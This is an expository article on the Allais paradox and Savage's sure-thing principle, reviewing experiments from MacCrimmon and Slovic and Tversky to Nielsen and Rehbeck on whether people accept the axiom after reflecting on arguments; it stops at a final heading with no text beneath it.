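# "Who Accepts Savage's Axiom?": Slovic and Tversky's test of whether reflection leads people to the sure-thing principle

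## Savage's mistake and his defence of the sure-thing principle

The sure-thing principle is an axiom of decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose when it does not know what will happen. It holds that if two options lead to the same outcome in some circumstances, that shared outcome should not affect which option a person prefers. The American statistician Leonard Savage built his theory of rational choice on it. The French economist Maurice Allais devised the best-known objection to it, a pair of choices in which many people violate the principle. Savage himself violated it when Allais presented him with the choices, but later decided he had made a mistake. In 1974 the psychologists Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky tested whether other people would reach the same verdict after reading the arguments, and in their first experiment most did not.

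### The Allais problem

In May 1952, Savage was presenting his axioms at a conference on decisions under risk in Paris. During a lunch break, Allais asked him about two hypothetical choices, according to *Savage's response to Allais as Broomean reasoning* (Dietrich, Staras and Sugden, 2020). *Foundations of Statistics* (Savage, 1972; first edition 1954) gives the choices in dollars. One is between Gambles 1 and 2, and the other is between Gambles 3 and 4.

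| | $2,500,000 | $500,000 | Nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | – | 100% | – |
| Gamble 2 | 10% | 89% | 1% |
| Gamble 3 | – | 11% | 89% |
| Gamble 4 | 10% | – | 90% |

Savage picked Gamble 1 and Gamble 4, a combination now known as the Allais pattern. Gamble 1 is attractive because it guarantees a fortune, and a one-in-ten chance of a bigger fortune may not make up for even a small risk of ending with nothing. In the other choice, the chances of winning are nearly equal, at 11% and 10%, so the much larger prize seems to make Gamble 4 better.

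The trouble is that no one who maximizes expected utility can strictly prefer both. Expected utility theory gives each outcome a number, its utility, which stands for how much the person wants it. The value of an option is the sum of the utilities of its outcomes, each multiplied by its probability, and a rational person takes the option with the highest value. The zero and the unit of the scale are free, as they are for temperature, so let $2,500,000 have utility 1, nothing have utility 0, and $500,000 have some utility v in between. The four gambles then have these values:

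- Gamble 1: v
- Gamble 2: 0.10 + 0.89v
- Gamble 3: 0.11v
- Gamble 4: 0.10

Preferring Gamble 1 to Gamble 2 requires v > 0.10 + 0.89v, which simplifies to 0.11v > 0.10. Preferring Gamble 4 to Gamble 3 requires 0.11v < 0.10. No value of v satisfies both inequalities. Someone whose v is above 10/11 should take Gambles 1 and 3, and someone whose v is below it should take Gambles 2 and 4. The theory therefore allows either caution or boldness, but it rules out switching between the two choices. This excludes both Gamble 1 with Gamble 4 and the reverse pattern, Gamble 2 with Gamble 3, for which nobody has offered a standard justification.

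### Two axioms that are easy to confuse

This algebra shows that one of the theory's axioms must fail, but not which one. There are two candidates, which people at the time often treated as the same axiom.

Savage introduced the sure-thing principle with a businessman deciding whether to buy a property before a presidential election. The businessman finds that he would want the property if he were sure of a Republican victory, and just as much if he were sure of a Democratic one, so he buys it without waiting for the result. Savage thought that hardly any other principle of decision was so readily accepted. This example states the principle loosely, while his formal axiom, P2, involves four options rather than two. Pawitan and Lee (2021), in *On rereading Savage*, point out that the businessman illustrates the simpler rule that an option which is better in every circumstance is better overall.

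Their own example is a race between horses A, B and C. One bet pays $100 if A wins, and another pays $100 if B wins. If both bets are changed so that each also pays $100 if C wins, P2 requires anyone who preferred the bet on A to still prefer it, since the change treats the two bets alike. More generally, if two acts have the same outcomes outside some event, replacing those outcomes with any others that the two acts share must not change the preference between them. The axiom concerns acts, which are lists of what happens in each possible state of the world, and it does not mention probabilities.

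The independence axiom concerns lotteries with stated probabilities. Let p, q and r be any lotteries, and let α be any probability strictly between 0 and 1. Under the axiom, a person weakly prefers p to q (likes it at least as much) if and only if they weakly prefer the mixture αp + (1 − α)r to the mixture αq + (1 − α)r. Starmer (2004), in *Friedman’s Risky Methodology*, uses a coin to explain the usual argument for the axiom, which comes from the economist Paul Samuelson. Suppose heads gives you p or q, depending on which option you chose, and tails gives you r either way. If tails comes up, your choice made no difference. According to the argument, because heads and tails can't both happen, what you would get on tails cannot make getting p on heads any better or worse.

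The two axioms share a motive but are not mathematically equivalent, as Mongin (2019) stresses in *The Allais paradox*. He adds that the participants in Paris often overlooked the difference, and that Allais himself aimed his example at Savage's principle, P2, when the proper target was the independence axiom. The original problem gives only probabilities, and P2 can't be applied without knowing which states of the world produce which prize. In a lottery with a hundred numbered tickets, for example, Gamble 3 could pay out on tickets 1 to 11 and Gamble 4 on tickets 12 to 21. The choice between them would then no longer match the choice between Gambles 1 and 2 ticket by ticket, and a person could show the Allais pattern without violating P2 taken alone.

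The preferences conflict with the sure-thing principle only if we describe the gambles using the same lottery tickets and assume that doing so changes nothing that matters. *Reconsiderations in the foundations of decision under uncertainty* (1987) calls this assumption the reduction principle, meaning that preferences between acts should depend only on the probabilities they give to outcomes. Savage's full set of axioms implies the principle, so he was free to assume it, but others can reject it.

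Mongin connects the independence axiom to the gambles with an extra lottery, L, which pays $2,500,000 with probability 10/11 and otherwise nothing. Gamble 2 is then an 11% chance of L and an 89% chance of $500,000, and Gamble 4 is an 11% chance of L and an 89% chance of nothing. Gambles 1 and 3 split in the same way, with $500,000 in place of L. The axiom allows us to ignore the 89% that the gambles in each pair share, so both choices reduce to $500,000 against L. This works only for someone who regards a lottery over lotteries as equivalent to the simple lottery with the same overall probabilities, as most decision theorists of the period did without question.

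### The hundred tickets

Savage's defence of his axiom begins from a table of the kind just described. Here it is with the prizes written out.

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 2 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 |
| Gamble 4 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $0 |

Savage reasoned that if one of tickets 12 to 100 were drawn, it would not matter which gamble he had picked in either choice. He therefore considered only tickets 1 to 11, for which the two choices are identical. Both then depend on whether he would give up an outright gift of $500,000 for ten chances in eleven of winning $2,500,000. He thought the reasoning up to this point had a claim to be universal, or objective. The last step was a matter of personal taste, and he preferred the gift. So he preferred Gamble 1 to Gamble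 2, as before, and Gamble 3 to Gamble 4, which reversed his answer at lunch.

Savage wrote that in changing his mind he had "corrected an error", and he saw that this was an odd thing to say about a preference. Preferences are subjective, so in one sense they can't be wrong. To explain how they can be wrong in another sense, he described a man buying a car for $2,134.56. The man considers adding a radio, which would bring the price to $2,228.41, and the difference seems trifling compared with the total. Then he reflects that if he already owned the car he would never pay $93.85 for a radio, and realizes that ordering it would be a mistake.

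Savage admitted that he still felt "an intuitive attraction" to his first answers. He also conceded that anyone whose preferences still conflict with the sure-thing principle after thorough deliberation must abandon or modify it.

### Which preference should go?

It is less clear than it seems why Savage corrected his preferences in the direction he did. Dietrich and colleagues analyse his account using ideas from the philosopher John Broome, who describes reasoning as a process in which a person forms a new attitude from existing ones by following a rule that seems right to them. Reasoning in this sense can add a preference but cannot delete one.

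They find four stages. Savage first carries his lunchtime preferences over to the ticket table, including his preference for Gamble 4 over Gamble 3. He then looks at tickets 1 to 11 and finds that, if one of them comes up, he would rather have the gift. This is a gut reaction, like his lunchtime answers. Only the third stage is reasoning. He would rather have Gamble 3 if one of tickets 1 to 11 comes up, and he is indifferent between the gambles if any other ticket does. One of tickets 1 to 11 might come up, so he would rather have Gamble 3. He now holds two opposite preferences about the same pair of gambles, and in the fourth stage one of them disappears, though nothing in the reasoning makes it disappear. Savage describes something similar earlier in the book, when he says that if he catches himself with preferences that run in a circle, he finds on inspection that at least one of them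 is no longer a preference.

Consistency requires only that Savage not hold both the old preference and the new one, so it doesn't determine which he should give up. He reached the new preference through an argument, but an argument is no more secure than its premises, and a key premise here was his gut reaction to a table. He hadn't misread anything at lunch, since the prizes and probabilities were in plain view. A different person could restore consistency by keeping Gamble 4 and giving up Gamble 1. Dietrich and colleagues explain Savage's choice by saying that he approved of the ticket table as the right way to see the problem. That was natural for him, because his theory is made of acts and states. Someone without that attachment might follow every step and still return to the old preference on going back to the list of probabilities.

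The car radio example doesn't settle this. People feel a difference less when the quantities around it are large, so $93.85 seems small beside the price of a car, and going from an 89% to a 90% chance of nothing seems smaller than going from 0% to 1%. In both cases, Savage assumed that people judge the difference more accurately when the surrounding quantities are small. He gave no reason for this, and economists who study small gambles often say the opposite, that people overreact to minor sums taken in isolation.

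### What Allais saw in the pattern

Allais thought the lunchtime answers needed no correcting because certainty is valuable. Gamble 1 is the only one of the four that cannot leave a person with nothing, so swapping it for Gamble 2 means giving up a sure thing. Swapping Gamble 3 for Gamble 4 also lowers the chance of winning by one percentage point, but Gamble 3 was never certain to pay. On this view, tickets 12 to 100 matter to the first choice even though they pay the same under both gambles, because they and the other eleven tickets together make the $500,000 certain in Gamble 1. In his argument about the coin, Samuelson considers each result separately, but certainty is a feature of the gamble as a whole.

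I take the real disagreement to be here, and no calculation will resolve it.

Mongin argues from a close study of the conference that Allais meant his example as a claim about how a rational person may choose, and that later readers have misread it as a refutation of a theory of behaviour. Allais held that very prudent people choose this way, including some who know the probability calculus well.

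A defender of expected utility could try to account for the value of certainty by describing the outcomes more finely, so that ending up with nothing after turning down a sure $500,000 counts as worse than just ending up with nothing. Savage discussed a similar reinterpretation, of a pilot who risks his life on a stunt, apparently for no gain, but whose behaviour fits the theory once we learn that he needs to prove his courage to his colleagues. Some reinterpretations like this seemed acceptable to him, while others saved the theory only by emptying it of content, and he saw no firm rule for telling them apart. In the Allais problem, he changed his answer instead of reinterpreting the outcomes.

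### From one man to people in general

Savage's report shows that a person can come to accept the axiom by reflecting on it. But it is only one case, and Savage had an unusual stake in the result.

Savage and the economist Milton Friedman made a much broader claim in a joint paper of December 1952, seven months after the lunch. They were defending expected utility as a description of what people do, and direct evidence was scarce. Starmer quotes them as calling the axioms "introspectively very appealing" and suggesting that a reader would not deliberately violate them. They thought this gave some reason to suppose that people tend to avoid flagrant violations.

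Starmer objects that Friedman and Savage's argument is missing a premise. My unwillingness to break a rule deliberately is a fact about my judgement, and it is evidence about my conduct only if people rarely act against rules they accept in this way. Friedman and Savage gave no evidence that they rarely do. Everyday observation is unlikely to provide it, because the axioms restrict combinations of choices, and in ordinary life we seldom see the same person make both choices in a combination. Thought experiments are not much better, because someone who has resolved never to break a rule will naturally imagine keeping it. Savage's own lapse is evidence against the premise, since hardly anyone was more committed to the axiom than he was.

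One could reply, as Allais roughly did, that Savage's mistake was to accept the axiom. Starmer therefore adds a case in which the norm is harder to dispute, since few people would defend letting the wording of a problem decide their choice. Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600 people. When the outcomes were described as lives saved, 72% chose the programme that would save 200 for certain. When they were described as deaths, only 22% chose the same programme, under which 400 would die.

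This objection is compatible with a more modest claim. People may well violate the sure-thing principle often, but those who do might regard the violation as a mistake, and correct it, once they understood the principle. This reflective defence of the axiom generalizes what Savage said about himself, and it needs evidence from other people.

### Can an experiment bear on a norm?

Gilboa (2010), in *Questions in Decision Theory*, would treat such evidence as decisive. He calls a mode of behaviour rational for a person if the person does not wish to change it after being shown an analysis of it. Regretting a bet because of a theoretical argument is therefore a sign of irrationality, but regretting it because it lost is not, since the loss is a new fact. A theory succeeds as a norm, and is worth teaching, if people who are shown it want to revise their choices; otherwise it fails as a norm as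 well as a description. Whether they do is an empirical question, and the answer may vary with education, profession or culture.

Gilboa acknowledges that the definition has an awkward consequence. Suppose A and B both show the Allais pattern, and a theorist explains the independence axiom to them. A understands it and wants to change her choice, while B doesn't understand it and sees no reason to change. By the definition, A behaved irrationally and B rationally. An experimenter who wants to learn about the axiom, and not just about B, therefore has to find out whether the people who stand by their choices understood the argument.

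The psychologist Baron (2012), in *The point of normative models in judgment and decision making*, takes the opposite view of where norms come from. In his view, they are standards for evaluating judgements and decisions, so we have to justify them independently of the judgements and decisions we observe, usually by philosophical and mathematical argument. If we assumed people are rational and derived the standard from what they do, we would conclude that they are rational and that nobody needs help in deciding better. This worry has less force against Gilboa, who looks at what people endorse after hearing an argument and not at their raw behaviour. But Baron's principle covers considered judgements too, since a whole group of people can endorse a fallacy.

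Savage's position is somewhere between these. He compared his axioms to rules of logic, and Dietrich and colleagues doubt that he would have given one up because a majority rejected it. But he also thought that each person has to test the theory against their own considered preferences. An experiment cannot replace that personal test, and for someone who agrees with Baron it cannot refute the sure-thing principle. It can still refute the reflective defence, because that defence is a prediction about what people will do once they understand the argument.

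## The 1974 study and the experiments around it

### MacCrimmon's interviews with executives

Kenneth MacCrimmon made an early attempt to check whether other people would correct themselves as Savage had, studying business executives for his doctorate in Los Angeles. *Descriptive and Normative Implications of the Decision-Theory Postulates* (MacCrimmon, 1968) used essentially Savage's axioms. According to Mongin, MacCrimmon had 38 subjects and designed an experiment for each of five axioms. One experiment used a version of the Allais problem, presented as a financial decision.

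After making their choices, the executives read two written answers, supposedly from other people who had faced the same problem. One was a choice of the equivalents of Gambles 2 and 4, defended much as Savage would have defended it. The other was a choice of Gambles 1 and 4, justified by the value of certainty. Each executive wrote down which answer they preferred and why. MacCrimmon repeated the procedure twice with minor variations and then interviewed the executives face to face. He checked that they had understood the answers and asked them to weigh the competing justifications, along with any others that had occurred to them.

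In the interviews, the executives, who made decisions for a living, moved towards the axioms, as the reflective defence predicts.

Slovic and Tversky doubted that the interview was neutral. An experimenter may think he is only explaining an argument, while the interviewee takes the explanation as a reason to agree. Mongin also objects that MacCrimmon didn't say how many of the executives who shifted made final choices that matched the reasons they endorsed. An executive who switched to Gambles 1 and 3 but still found the appeal to certainty more convincing would count towards the shift, although the axiom had not persuaded them.

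A study of probability judgements, a related topic, gives some support to this worry. In their review *Behavioral Decision Theory*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1977) report that Donnell and DuCharme's subjects answered optimally once they had been told the correct response, but that the improvement did not carry over to a different task. MacCrimmon's interview came last, so he had no later choices to show whether his executives had learned a principle or had just agreed with him.

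### Dr. S and Dr. A

In their first experiment, Slovic and Tversky replaced the interview with a second round of choices. They asked 29 people to make hypothetical choices in the Allais problem, presented in its original form as a list of prizes and probabilities. Each person then read an argument against their own choices. Those who had shown the Allais pattern read a defence of the sure-thing principle by a fictional Dr. S, and those who had conformed to expected utility read a defence of the Allais pattern by a fictional Dr. A. Everyone could then reconsider.

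Because this design treats the two positions alike, it can distinguish two possibilities that MacCrimmon's could not. If people dislike changing their minds, both doctors should fail to persuade their readers. If thinking about the sure-thing principle makes people especially likely to accept it, Dr. S should persuade a larger share of his readers than Dr. A does of his.

Dietrich and colleagues report that most people in both groups kept their original choices, and that Dr. A was slightly more persuasive than Dr. S. This counts against the reflective defence. Stubbornness could explain why so few people followed Dr. S, but not why he had no advantage over Dr. A.

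Published accounts disagree about when 17 of the 29 participants showed the Allais pattern. Dietrich and colleagues give this figure (59%) for the first choices, and say the other 12 participants took the less risky gamble in both problems (Gambles 1 and 3). Mongin gives it for the choices participants made after reading the arguments. Neither account gives the number who switched in each direction. The accounts could both be right, since the total would stay at 17 if equal numbers switched each way. In that case, Dr. A would have had the better success rate, because he had only 12 people to persuade and Dr. S had 17.

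The disagreement matters little to the main finding. Suppose 17 people started with the Allais pattern. Most of them kept it, so at most 8 gave it up. Most of the other 12 also kept their choices, so at most 5 adopted it. If Dr. A converted a larger share of his readers than Dr. S did, and his converts made the choices he recommended, then between 15 and 22 people showed the Allais pattern at the end. The final number is 17 on Mongin's account. Either way, more than half of the group finished with choices that violate expected utility theory.

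However, the sample of 29 people was very small. A 95% confidence interval around 17 out of 29 runs from about 41% to 74%, so the Allais pattern could easily be a minority view in the population these people came from. The comparison between the two doctors is even weaker. For example, using invented figures, if Dr. S had converted 5 of 17 people and Dr. A 4 of 12, one more convert for Dr. S would have reversed their order. Dietrich and colleagues treat the sample as too small for statistically significant results. The experiment does count against a strong form of the reflective defence, the claim that nearly everyone who reads Savage's argument comes to accept it.

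Later writers also cite the 1974 paper when discussing a problem devised by Daniel Ellsberg, in which some of the probabilities are unknown. The figures above are only for the Allais problem.

### Did they understand the argument?

The 1974 experiment dropped the interview, so subjects read their argument and nobody questioned them about it afterwards. Some of the people who rejected Dr. S may have followed every step and disagreed, while others may have skimmed the page. Their second choices would look the same, a difficulty that Gilboa acknowledged in his definition of rationality.

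MacCrimmon could find out whether an executive had understood the axiom only by talking to them, which might push them towards agreement. Slovic and Tversky put less pressure on their subjects but gave up this check on understanding. They discuss the objection that there is no valid way to tell someone who rejects the axiom from someone who has failed to understand it. They also discuss the suggestion that people accept the axiom more readily the more deeply they understand it. If that is true, more explanation should produce more acceptance. One page from Dr. S did not increase acceptance much, but one page may be too little explanation.

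Some pressure to agree remained, since a named expert was telling each person that they had chosen badly. But this pressure would have encouraged people to switch, and most did not, so it is a better objection to MacCrimmon's result than to this one. Pressure not to switch is harder to dismiss, because people who have just committed to an answer may defend it out of pride or a wish to seem consistent. That would keep both groups where they started and could hide a real difference between the two arguments.

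### The second experiment

Slovic and Tversky ran another experiment, with 39 new subjects by Mongin's count, that most summaries of the 1974 paper leave out. The problems and arguments were the same, but this time the subjects read the arguments and rated them on a numerical scale before choosing between the gambles.

Their ratings tended to favour Allais's argument, but their choices clearly conformed to expected utility. Mongin calls the two severely discrepant.

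In the first experiment, most people who chose the Allais pattern kept it after hearing the case for Savage's axiom. In the second, people heard the case before they chose anything, and the Allais pattern did not dominate. This makes it hard to summarize the paper as showing that people reject the axiom even after hearing the case for it. One explanation for the difference is that subjects in the second experiment had no earlier choice to defend. If so, some people in the first experiment kept the Allais pattern because they had already chosen it, and the reflective defence of the axiom is stronger than that experiment suggests.

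However, these subjects rated the argument against the axiom as the better one, so a defender of the axiom can't claim them as converts.

Conforming choices may not show that someone accepts the axiom. A person who always prefers the safer gamble will choose Gambles 1 and 3, and so satisfy expected utility theory, without having any view about shared outcomes. Such a person might well admire Allais's argument for the value of certainty. According to Dietrich and colleagues, all 12 people who conformed in the first experiment were of this kind. Two of the four possible combinations of choices satisfy the theory, so even someone who tossed a coin for each choice would conform half the time.

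This explanation fits both the ratings and the choices, but nothing in the accounts of the experiment confirms it. The groups of 29 and 39 people might also have differed by chance.

Mongin says Slovic and Tversky drew no overall conclusion, because they could not reconcile their two experiments, and that they ended on a sceptical note. He regrets they did not run more experiments. In their 1977 review, Slovic and colleagues still listed challenges to the acceptability of the utility axioms among the ways psychology was changing the study of how people ought to decide.

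In 1979 Tversky and Kahneman published prospect theory, an account of how people actually choose between gambles. In a passage that Dietrich and colleagues quote, they wrote that the departures from expected utility in their theory must lead to "normatively unacceptable consequences", and that decision makers normally correct such anomalies when they notice them. Dietrich and colleagues find this strikingly close to Savage's account of his own lapse, except that Savage described how he had reasoned his way out of it. The claim is surprising coming from Tversky, since in his experiment five years earlier most people did not correct the anomaly when it was shown to them.

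### Lists of probabilities and tables of tickets

The interview may explain why MacCrimmon and the first 1974 experiment got opposite results, but so may the way the gambles were presented. MacCrimmon specified which states of the world produced which payoff, as in Savage's table of lottery tickets, while Slovic and Tversky gave only the probabilities. A table of tickets makes the shared outcome easy to see, because it sits in one column with the same prize in both rows. In a list of probabilities, the reader has to split Gamble 4's 90% chance of nothing to find the 89% that it shares with Gamble 3. Mongin thinks the return to probabilities could itself have moved people's final choices towards the Allais pattern.

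It can't be the whole explanation, since Slovic and Tversky used the same problems in their second experiment and the choices favoured expected utility. The two research programmes also differed in their subjects and in how they presented the arguments. MacCrimmon's executives saw arguments for both sides, apparently from their peers, while each of the 29 people in the first 1974 experiment saw only the opposing argument, from an expert. Because the studies differed in so many ways, comparing them can't isolate the effect of the display.

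In a single study, Moskowitz (1974) showed people the same choice problems in different visual forms. Between the first and second rounds of choices, he had them read arguments and discuss them freely with each other. By the second round they had moved towards expected utility, but a significant proportion still made the Allais choices. Mongin counts this as a result in favour of the paradox. It could equally count as partial support for Savage, since the group moved in the direction he would have predicted. The result fits the reflective defence if it is a claim about a tendency, but not if it is a claim about everyone.

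The reason for a shift after a discussion is also unclear. Talking with others may help people understand an argument they would have missed on the page, and it removes the experimenter's authority from the conversation, but people also go along with a confident majority.

According to *Effects of losses and event splitting on the Allais paradox*, the paradox is real and robust when people see it in the standard form with large gains, but experiments that change the presentation have had mixed results.

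The form of the problem also matters because the two forms test different axioms. The version with tickets tests P2, and the version with probabilities tests independence. Mongin criticizes MacCrimmon for using states, because on his reading this changes the meaning of the independence axiom that the Allais problem was supposed to test. This criticism seems too harsh, since MacCrimmon described his axioms as essentially Savage's, and testing whether people accept Savage's axiom requires giving them states.

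The same point makes the 1974 result more ambiguous than the title *Who Accepts Savage's Axiom?* suggests. A person who keeps the Allais pattern when looking at a list of probabilities may be rejecting the sure-thing principle, or may accept it for tickets and reject only the reduction principle, which Savage needed to connect the two forms of the problem. Only keeping the pattern when looking at the ticket table would rule out the second possibility.

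### MacCrimmon and Larsson's rules

MacCrimmon returned to the topic with Stig Larsson in 1979. Earlier experimenters had shown people arguments about particular gambles, so a subject's approval might depend on the prizes in the example. MacCrimmon and Larsson asked 19 people to make many choices and then to judge general rules, most of them worded as instructions. Some rules restated axioms of expected utility theory, including several versions of independence. Others, such as a rule to prefer certainty in some circumstances, contradicted them. Subjects rated each rule from 0 (complete disagreement) to 10 (complete agreement). MacCrimmon and Larsson did not interview the subjects or ask them to make the choices a second time.

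The choices covered two ways of violating the independence axiom. The Allais problem is an example of the common consequence effect, in which people's preference between two gambles changes when the outcome the gambles share changes. In the common ratio effect, their preference changes when the chances of winning in both gambles are multiplied by the same number. For example, multiplying the chances by 0.11 turns a choice between $500,000 for certain and a 10/11 chance of $2,500,000 into a choice between an 11% chance of $500,000 and a 10% chance of $2,500,000, which are Gambles 3 and 4. Under the axiom, a person who prefers the certain $500,000 must also prefer Gamble 3, but many people who prefer the certain money prefer Gamble 4.

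For both effects, subjects on average rated the rule about certainty higher than the rules of expected utility theory. Mongin warns against making much of this, because the average ratings were all fairly high, which suggests that subjects tended to agree with whatever they read. Someone who gives independence 8 out of 10 and a rule that contradicts it 9 has not really decided between them.

Comparing people's marks with their own choices is more informative. For the common ratio effect, the two roughly matched. Three of the 19 subjects always chose in line with expected utility, and they gave its rules a very slightly higher average mark than the certainty rule. Twelve clearly chose against it, and they marked the certainty rule notably higher. The remaining four were inconsistent. On average, then, the twelve who violated the axiom favoured the rule that supported their choices, which is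 some evidence that they were not merely careless. But the average doesn't show how many of them preferred that rule.

The results for the common consequence effect were much less orderly. Ten of the 19 subjects chose entirely in line with expected utility, yet these ten gave the rules of expected utility a lower average mark than the rule about certainty. Slovic and Tversky had found the same mismatch in their second experiment, where choices favoured Savage but judgements favoured Allais. Finding it again with different materials makes it less likely that the earlier result was due to chance, although ten people are too few to settle the matter.

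MacCrimmon and Larsson concluded that "many careful, intelligent decision makers" seem to violate some of the axioms, even after reflecting on their choices. This was a notable change of emphasis for MacCrimmon, since the executives he had studied earlier had moved towards the axioms. But the 1979 subjects had no chance to revise their choices after considering the rules, so the study shows what they approved of but not whether they would have changed their choices.

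### Whose verdict should count?

The sample size an experimenter needs depends on the version of the reflective defence being tested. One person who understands the sure-thing principle and still rejects it is a counterexample to the claim that everyone who understands it will accept it, and even a sample of 19 might include such a person. None of these studies is large enough to provide much evidence about the weaker claim that most people would accept it. The studies are also hard to use against the universal claim, because a counterexample has to be a person who understood the principle, and the experimenters mostly reported averages and totals.

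Mongin argues that the experimenters should have reported on individuals. Allais had wanted to know what rational people choose, but he picked those people in advance, mainly other decision theorists, and professional reputation is a poor guide to rationality. Mongin would instead use the experiment to select them. Subjects would choose between gambles, then judge general rules in the manner of MacCrimmon and Larsson, then choose again as in the first 1974 experiment. He would count as rational only those subjects whose final choices agreed with the rules they had endorsed, whether those rules came from Savage or from Allais.

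A person could pass this test by repeating themselves without thinking. Mongin therefore wants new gambles in the second round, so that subjects have to apply a rule to a case they haven't seen. This would also deal with the problem in Donnell and DuCharme's study, where people could give the right answer to one task but not to the next.

Another weakness is that the choices were unpaid, so participants lost nothing by answering thoughtlessly about an imaginary $500,000 or by refusing to revise their answers. But Savage's choices at lunch were hypothetical too, and he still reflected on them and changed his mind.

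By 2019 Mongin knew of only one attempt to carry out a plan like his, in Vincent Eli's 2017 Paris doctoral thesis. Among the subjects Eli classified as rational in his experiment, more endorsed a rule based on certainty than a rule based on expected utility. Mongin wanted the result checked with a wider set of rules before he relied on it.

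## Later experiments on understanding and revising choices

### Paid choices with numbered tickets

Humphrey and Kruse, economists at the University of Osnabrück, addressed the small sample and imaginary prizes of the first 1974 experiment by recruiting 147 people and paying them. Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026) say in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* that the results validate what Slovic and Tversky found. That is fair, although the figures support Savage's axiom more than this description suggests.

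Subjects made 30 choices between lotteries online. Two of these choices formed an Allais problem, and subjects later made those two again. Each lottery appeared as a strip of a hundred numbered tickets, and in both Allais choices, tickets 26 to 100 paid the same whichever lottery the subject chose. Before repeating the choices, subjects who had violated the sure-thing principle read Savage's argument for it, and those who had complied read Allais's argument for departing from it. A computer picked one of the 32 choices at random and paid each subject according to it, so any choice could affect their earnings.

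| First choices | Complied afterwards | Allais pattern afterwards | Reverse pattern afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 87 complied, then read Allais's argument | 54 | 31 | 2 |
| 60 violated, then read Savage's argument | 32 | 19 | 9 |
| All 147 | 86 | 50 | 11 |

Of the 147 people, 60 violated the principle before reading an argument and 61 did so afterward, or about 41% both times. Savage's argument had the higher success rate, as 32 of its 60 readers (53%) switched to following the principle, while 33 of the 87 people who read Allais's argument (38%) switched to violating it. Almost equal numbers moved in each direction because Savage's argument went to the smaller group. If 100 of the 147 people had begun as violators and switched at the same rates, there would have been about 65 violators at the end. The lack of change in the total therefore depends partly on how many people began as violators.

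Humphrey and Kruse concluded that Allais was right and that violating the sure-thing principle can be reasonable. They inferred that Allais's argument was the more persuasive because 31 people moved from complying to the Allais pattern and only 16 moved the other way. But many more people read Allais's argument than Savage's, so the proportions persuaded are a better comparison than the totals. The published counts imply that between 33 and 42 people started with the Allais pattern, so Savage's argument persuaded between 38% and 48% of them to comply. Allais's argument persuaded 36% of its readers. The two arguments were therefore about equally persuasive, which gives little support to the reflective defence of the principle but does not favour Allais either.

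Their other main finding was that the Allais pattern was not significantly more common than its reverse at first, but outnumbered it by 50 to 11 after people read the arguments. However, 31 of those 50 people had just read a recommendation of the Allais pattern and had not read Savage's reply. Humphrey and Kruse acknowledge that arguing for two positions and not for the third can produce this result.

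The other 19 people matter more for the reflective defence, because they read Savage's argument and still ended with the Allais pattern. The tickets were in front of them, so they could not have been rejecting only the reduction principle, as people in the 1974 experiment might have been. Unless they misunderstood the argument, they rejected Savage's axiom itself.

### Were they just obeying?

People might switch because an economist seems to want them to. Humphrey and Kruse told subjects that there were no right answers and that they did not have to follow the advice. They also reasoned that if people were simply obeying, the same share would switch whichever argument they read. But 53% followed Savage and 36% followed Allais, a statistically significant difference.

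This check is weaker than it looks because Savage's readers included everyone who had shown the reverse pattern, and at least 59% of those people switched to complying with the axiom. Among people who started with the Allais pattern, Savage's lead over Allais shrinks to between 2 and 13 percentage points, which is too small to rule out much obedience. Even the full difference shows only that obedience can't explain everything, since some people in each group could still have been obeying.

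Kruse's doctoral research provides a better test of whether subjects switch to please the experimenter. Some subjects saw only the argument against their choices. Others saw the arguments for and against, so they had no clear sign of which choice the experimenter wanted. Seeing both arguments made no difference to how often subjects switched.

### Adopting a rule before choosing

In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) first asked people which rules, or axioms, they wanted their choices to follow, instead of arguing with them about their choices. Their 110 subjects were mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University. They showed each rule as a picture in which coloured circles stood for lotteries the subject had not seen. Subjects could either have the rule applied to a choice or make the choice themselves, and this decision could affect their pay.

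The subjects then chose between lotteries that earlier studies had found likely to produce violations. Finally, Nielsen and Rehbeck showed them each case in which they had broken a rule they had adopted. The subjects could change their choices, drop the rule, do both, or do neither.

The axiom tested in this experiment was independence, the counterpart of the sure-thing principle for lotteries with stated probabilities, though Humphrey and Kruse describe it as a test of the sure-thing principle itself. Of the subjects, 83% adopted independence, and 75% of those who did then violated it at least once. Across all six axioms, people who had adopted an axiom violated it about as often as people who had not (30% and 24% of the time). Friedman and Savage's argument requires that people rarely violate axioms they accept, but these subjects often did.

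Subjects responded as follows when Nielsen and Rehbeck pointed out the conflicts. The percentages are shares of violations, not of people, and one person could account for several violations.

| Axiom | Violations | Left the conflict | Dropped the axiom | Changed choices to fit | Other changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six | 468 | 37% | 13% | 47% | 3% |
| Independence | 96 | 47% | 16% | 34% | 3% |
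| Branch independence | 22 | 41% | 0% | 55% | 5% |
| Transitivity | 41 | 17% | 5% | 66% | 12% |

Nielsen and Rehbeck call a violation a mistake if the person would not maintain it after understanding the axiom and what it implies for their choices. They emphasize that people who resolved a conflict between an axiom and their choices usually changed the choices. For independence, people changed their choices in 33 cases and dropped the axiom in 15. In another 45 cases, nearly half, they kept both the axiom and the choices that violated it. People therefore corrected only about a third of the independence violations, so these data do not show that most violations of independence are mistakes. Nielsen and Rehbeck say only that violations can be mistakes.

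Nielsen and Rehbeck suspect that tiredness partly explains the 45. Across all the axioms, people left 31% of conflicts unresolved at their first opportunity to revise and 40% at their last, although this difference could easily be due to chance. In another version of the experiment, where declining a rule cost $1 and people had more conflicts to work through, the share left unresolved rose from 33% to 65%.

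Fatigue doesn't explain why independence did so much worse than some other axioms. The conflicts came in random order, yet people left only 13% of the consistency conflicts unresolved. Consistency is the rule that someone who chooses p over q should do so every time. Independence involves mixtures of lotteries, and people may have found it hard to see what they had done wrong. They may also have liked the rule in general but wanted an exception, which amounts to rejecting the axiom because it allows none.

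Branch independence is closer to the Allais problem because it applies the sure-thing principle's rule about shared outcomes to lotteries, and the Allais pattern violates it directly. Subjects corrected 12 of their 22 violations and never dropped the rule. This is the experiment's most encouraging result for Savage, but it comes from a single test with few violations.

### A rule that nobody should want

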